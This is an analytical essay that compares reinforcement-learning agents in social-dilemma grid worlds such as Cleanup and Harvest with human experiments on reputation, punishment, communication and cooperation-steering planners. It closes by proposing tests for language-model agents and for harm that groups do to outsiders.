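Perolat and colleagues call their approach reductionist. They point out that people who share a resource bargain, try to build consensus, think about each other's thoughts and appeal to local officials, while their agents can do none of this. Leibo and colleagues likewise say that their model covers only cooperation that arises by habit and not by deliberation, because their learning algorithm belongs to a family that some researchers regard as a theory of habit learning in animals.

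On this view, a grid world is a source of hypotheses to test on people. The best argument for this view is that larger networks made agents defect more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack. People who want to use these results to explain a real dispute must therefore first decide which game it resembles, and they can't settle that by simulation. Grid worlds do produce hypotheses that few people would have thought of. For example, more patient agents defected more in both games, and a psychologist could check whether patient people do the same.

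Other researchers hope to use these worlds as stand-ins for social situations. Their best argument is that learning agents find their own strategies, whereas a game theorist usually chooses a few in advance and compares them. For example, Perolat and colleagues' agents learned to save the apples by removing each other from the field, which the researchers had not assumed would happen. Perolat and colleagues also ask how much human sophistication is needed to manage a shared resource, since other animals do it too.

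Simulations can also cover situations that experiments with people cannot. *Analysing public goods games using reinforcement learning* uses learning agents to study cooperation in large groups, because experiments with people rarely include more than a few dozen players. Leibo and colleagues suggest simulating the effects of outside interventions and think this could inform policy.

A simulation is most useful where no human data exist to check it. If nobody has compared the agents with people, their results are only hypotheses about how people would behave. Researchers can reduce this problem by first comparing agents and people in small groups. If the agents correctly predict how people's behavior changes as groups grow from five players to twenty, their prediction for two hundred deserves some weight.

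### People and agents in Cleanup

The closest comparison comes from *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which 120 people played Cleanup in 24 groups of five. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

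Each group played seven two-minute episodes in each of two conditions, with half the groups starting in each. In the identifiable condition, everyone had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of the five players had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other four players looked alike and each person saw only their own bar. Players received £15 plus half a penny per point.

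For comparison, the researchers trained 120 agents for each condition. Besides the reward for apples, each agent received a term that represents concern for reputation:

−α · max(c̄ − c, 0) − β · max(c − c̄, 0)

Here, c is how much the agent has recently cleaned and c̄ is the group's average. The weights were about 2.7 for α and 0.18 for β, so the penalty for cleaning less than average was 15 times the penalty for cleaning more than average by the same amount. In the anonymous condition, the researchers added heavy noise to agents' information about each other's cleaning.

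| Average per episode | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's return (points) | 1,227 | 982 | 604 | 339 |
| Steps the group spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 422 | 299 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Territoriality score | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

People and agents both cleaned more and earned more when identifiable. The return rose by 25% for people and 78% for agents.

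Hughes and colleagues (2025) describe the human result as anonymity destroying cooperation, which is too strong. Anonymous groups still did 85% of the cleaning and earned 80% of the points. In groups where all five people cleaned little, each ate about 110 apples, or 550 for the group, so the anonymous groups were far from collapse. (The 2025 paper gives a rate of one point for every two apples in one place, but its totals fit only the rate of one point per apple in the 2021 paper.)

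The incentives for people and agents matched better. A person who cleaned little while the other four cleaned ate 466 apples, compared with 372 each when all five cleaned. A lone cleaner ate 150, more than the 110 that each person ate when nobody cleaned much. This is greed without fear, the same pattern that the 2018 experiments and SocialJax found for agents in Cleanup. The first person to start cleaning was therefore probably not making a sacrifice. These figures come from sorting people by how much they cleaned, with 76 steps as the dividing line, so groups with and without a cleaner may have differed in other ways.

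### Why the match is weaker than it looks

Making players identifiable changed both their colours and the information on the screen. In a questionnaire, 94% of participants said they had paid attention to the five bars, but only 33% said the same of the single bar. People may have cleaned more to protect their reputation, or because the bars reminded them to clean and showed when others had stopped. They did report more concern about what others thought of their cleaning when they were identifiable, with an average of 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.8. A third condition, with five bars that players could not match to anyone, would separate the effect of reputation from the effect of information.

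The anonymity effect is partly built into the agents. They clean because of the reputation term, and the noise corrupts the comparison on which that term depends. The simulation therefore shows that a concern for reputation could produce the human pattern, but not that it did. Hughes and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that other models might fit the same facts.

The turn-taking scores also need to be compared with chance. The score is 0 if one player makes every visit to the river and 1 if all five rotate perfectly. If a randomly chosen player made each visit, the expected score would be about 0.59. The agents' 0.75 is clearly higher, while the human scores of 0.58 and 0.62 are close to chance. If some people rarely cleaned, chance would give a lower score, so the human groups may have rotated more than this comparison suggests. Shuffling the order of visits within each episode and recalculating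 the score would show whether they did. Even in the researchers' analysis, turn-taking accounts for only 29% of identifiability's effect on group return for humans and 47% for agents.

Territoriality has a similar weakness. When all five players enter the river, the score is 1 divided by the average number of players who visit each cell. A score of 0.36 means about 2.8 of the five visited each cell on average, and 0.42 means about 2.4. A group that spends more time in the river will overlap more, even if its members don't change how they divide the work.

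People and agents also played different versions of the game. The human version ran for 2,000 steps instead of 1,000, and apples grew at their highest rate whenever pollution was below 30%. In the agents' version, apples grew that fast only when the river was completely clean. When a fifth of the river was polluted, an apple was about six times as likely to appear at an empty site in each step of the human version as in the agents' version. The researchers made these changes because people react more slowly than agents. The changes are reasonable, but they make only the direction of the effects comparable, not the scores.

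The agents and the people also reached similar behaviour in different ways. Each agent trained for 100 million steps (100,000 episodes), and the researchers think that the reputation term mainly helped the agents to discover cleaning. People learned from a tutorial that cleaning makes apples grow, then played 14 episodes. They did not improve significantly in either condition, so slow trial and error during the experiment does not explain why they cleaned more when identifiable.

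Finally, the agents' statistics are less impressive than they appear, because the researchers drew all 24 groups for each condition from a single trained population. The very small p-values show that the two populations differ, but a second training run could have produced a larger or smaller gap.

### Does guilt sustain public goods?

In the 2018 Cleanup experiments, agents with the guilt-like term cleaned and ordinary agents did not, so the term caused the cleaning. It is less clear that the term represents guilt. It responds only to earning more than others, while a person can also feel guilty about breaking a promise to someone richer, so "discomfort at being ahead" would be a more accurate name.

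Hughes and colleagues (2025) argue that a guilt term does not explain what people did. This kind of guilt depends on how rewards are distributed, not on who receives them, so it should work equally well when everyone looks alike. But people cleaned less when they were anonymous, so something else must have affected their behavior.

This is a good argument against guilt as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule guilt out. Participants had little reason to feel this kind of guilt because the display never showed them what the others had earned, whereas the agents in the 2018 experiments could see everyone's running totals. Guilt may also have contributed to the cleaning that anonymous groups still did. An experimenter could test this by showing or hiding the players' earnings while keeping them anonymous.

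### Fines and talk in a human commons

Harvest also has a human counterpart. In *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen et al., 2010), more than 400 students harvested a shared resource in a real-time computer game, where they could pay to fine each other. Fines did not increase the harvest unless the players could also communicate.

In the 2018 version of Harvest, agents with the envy term kept the apples growing without talking, by fining those who took too many. One possible reason they differed from people is practice. Over thousands of episodes, an agent can learn which of its actions lead to fines, while a person who receives an unexplained fine in a short experiment may take it as an insult. The time-out beam in the apple field works differently from a fine because it removes a harvester whether or not the harvester learns anything. Results for one kind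 of punishment therefore don't necessarily hold for the others.

Territories are another partial match between the agents and people. Perolat and colleagues note that people in a similar laboratory game often divided the resource into separate territories, as some fishing communities do. In their own experiment, the only agent with a beam also held a territory. However, the people had reached a cooperative solution, while the agent used its beam to keep out eleven others that could not shoot back.

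Talking also helps people cooperate when there are no fines. Ostrom's *Beyond Markets and States* summarises experiments in which isolated, anonymous people overharvested a shared resource. Letting them communicate reduced the overharvesting and raised their joint earnings, although standard game theory predicts that talk without enforceable promises would change nothing.

### An agent that steers human groups

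Researchers can also test whether something learned in simulation works on people. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) did this with a network game instead of a grid world. Sixteen people played 15 rounds for real money. In each round, a player could pay 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.10. A planner then recommended making or breaking links between players, who were free to refuse.

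The researchers trained a neural network to act as a planner in games with simulated players and compared it with simpler planners in games with groups of real people. Across all conditions, about 70% of players cooperated in the first round.

| Planner | People | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None (links stay fixed) | 176 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 208 | 57.0% |
| Separates defectors from cooperators | 176 | 61.2% |
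| Trained network | 208 | 77.7% |

The trained planner linked cooperators to each other and moved defectors into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. It was lenient at first and protected cooperators more as the game went on.

Follow-up experiments tested why this worked. The researchers wrote a simple planner with the same tendencies, and it raised cooperation about as much as the trained network did. Cooperation declined under a planner that created a similar number of links without using players' past actions, and it fell steeply under one that created as many links as possible. The number of links therefore did not cause the increase. Few grid-world studies isolate a cause this carefully.

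The result supports using simulations as stand-ins for people, provided the simulated players are based on human data. McKee and colleagues (2023) had fitted theirs to choices that real people made in the simpler conditions. Agents that learn only from their own reward might have misled the planner. People cooperated more under the trained planner even though immediate earnings gave them no reason to switch, since defectors earned at least as much as cooperators throughout.

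Results like these do not always carry over to a new experiment. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) placed programmed bots in some of 64 networks totaling 1,024 people. When the bots intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4%. The planner that separated defectors from cooperators drew on this work, but cooperation under it fell to 61.2%. The experiments differed in several ways, including who made the changes and how cooperative people were at the start.

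### What the worlds leave out

Leaving a feature out of a model is most serious when adding it would reverse a result rather than only change its size.

| Missing from most grid worlds | What happens when it is present | Could it reverse a result? |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | People overharvest less, and fines begin to help | Yes |
| Choice of partners | With a good planner, cooperation rises instead of falling | Yes |
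| Contracts | Agents can learn to cooperate in Cleanup | Yes, for the failure of selfish agents |
| Reputation | People in Cleanup earn 25% more when identifiable | Not in that experiment |
| Shared history | People arrive with habits, norms and experience of games | Unknown |
| Real stakes | Free riding brings gains that matter | Possibly |
| Outsiders | Gains for the group may be losses for others | Yes, for whether cooperation is good |

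Of these, communication matters most for claims about people. A grid world in which selfish agents destroy a shared resource resembles the isolated, anonymous groups in Ostrom's account, so it is weak evidence about a village whose members meet every week. Machines can also benefit from communication. *Cooperating with machines* describes an algorithm that combines reinforcement learning with a way to send signals. In a range of two-player repeated games, it cooperated with people at levels that rivalled cooperation between people.

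Contracts are easier to add to a grid world than conversation. Hughes and colleagues (2025) list formal contracts among the additions that have led agents to cooperate in Cleanup. If a real community can enforce agreements, a simulation without contracts will probably underestimate how much its members cooperate.

Participants played for real money, but the stakes were unrealistically small. Someone who stopped cleaning while the other four continued would have eaten about 93 more apples, worth 47 pence, in a two-minute episode. People may give up 47 pence to look considerate in front of strangers but behave differently when a season's income is at stake. Larger payments would test this, and so would letting players lose money they had already earned.

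### Language-model agents

Language models fill some of these gaps. They can communicate in ordinary language, and they were trained on a large amount of human writing about fairness, promises and betrayal. A few findings from the grid worlds seem to hold for them, although the evidence is still limited.

Some patterns seen in trained agents also appear with language models. Both worlds in OpenSocialJax passed the test for a social dilemma with language models as players, and the work there was divided unevenly, as it often is among trained agents in Cleanup. The parallel in *Avalon-M1* is weaker. Its model's good teamwork did not carry over to the Stag Hunt, much as some Melting Pot agents trained on group reward did badly with strangers.

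Other findings are less likely to hold for language models. Ordinary learners in SocialJax's Cleanup earned nothing, perhaps because they never discovered that cleaning the river makes apples grow. A language model can read this rule in its instructions, so if it doesn't clean, ignorance is a less likely reason. It may still clean badly because it gets lost on the map, so the experimenter should first check that it can clean when told to.

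Another problem is that a language model, unlike a network trained from scratch, may clean a polluted river beside a shared orchard because it has learned the moral of similar stories. An experimenter could test for this by changing the rules so that cleaning no longer helps the apples, stating the change clearly and keeping the rest of the wording. A model that continued to clean would be following the story and not the incentives. Another version could keep the rules and replace "river", "waste" and "clean" with neutral labels. *Coopshift* (2026) offers a further check because it varies the giver's loss and the benefit of giving separately, and a model repeating a memorised moral would not adjust its giving to those amounts.

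Running one language model a hundred times also differs from testing a hundred people, because the copies share the same training and tend to behave alike. The result therefore describes one model under one set of instructions. To support a claim about language models in general, researchers need to test several models and several wordings of the instructions.

To compare language models directly with people, researchers could repeat the human Cleanup experiment with groups of models, both with and without names and records of who has cleaned. If hiding this information made no difference, the models would lack something that affects how people cooperate, even if they cleaned as often as people did.

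### Cooperation against outsiders

Most measures of cooperation discussed so far count only the group's members. A group can therefore score well by harming outsiders. Some teams in the 2023 Melting Pot contest did so with agents that attacked any player who did not give the team's signal.

A small change to Cleanup would make it possible to measure the harm that a group's cooperation does to outsiders. Suppose the cleaning beam pushed waste downstream into the field of a sixth agent that could not reach the other five. If cleaning raised the five agents' total return by 300 and lowered the sixth agent's by 400, the six together would be 100 worse off. The five might still share their return equally, and a Schelling diagram for them alone would show a normal public good.

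Researchers could then offer a slower way to clean that doesn't harm the sixth field. Sparing the outsider would lower the group's return, and researchers can vary by how much, just as they can vary how much return an agent gives up by helping. Training one set of groups with the sixth agent in view and another with it hidden would show whether groups respond to the outsider or avoid the harm by accident.
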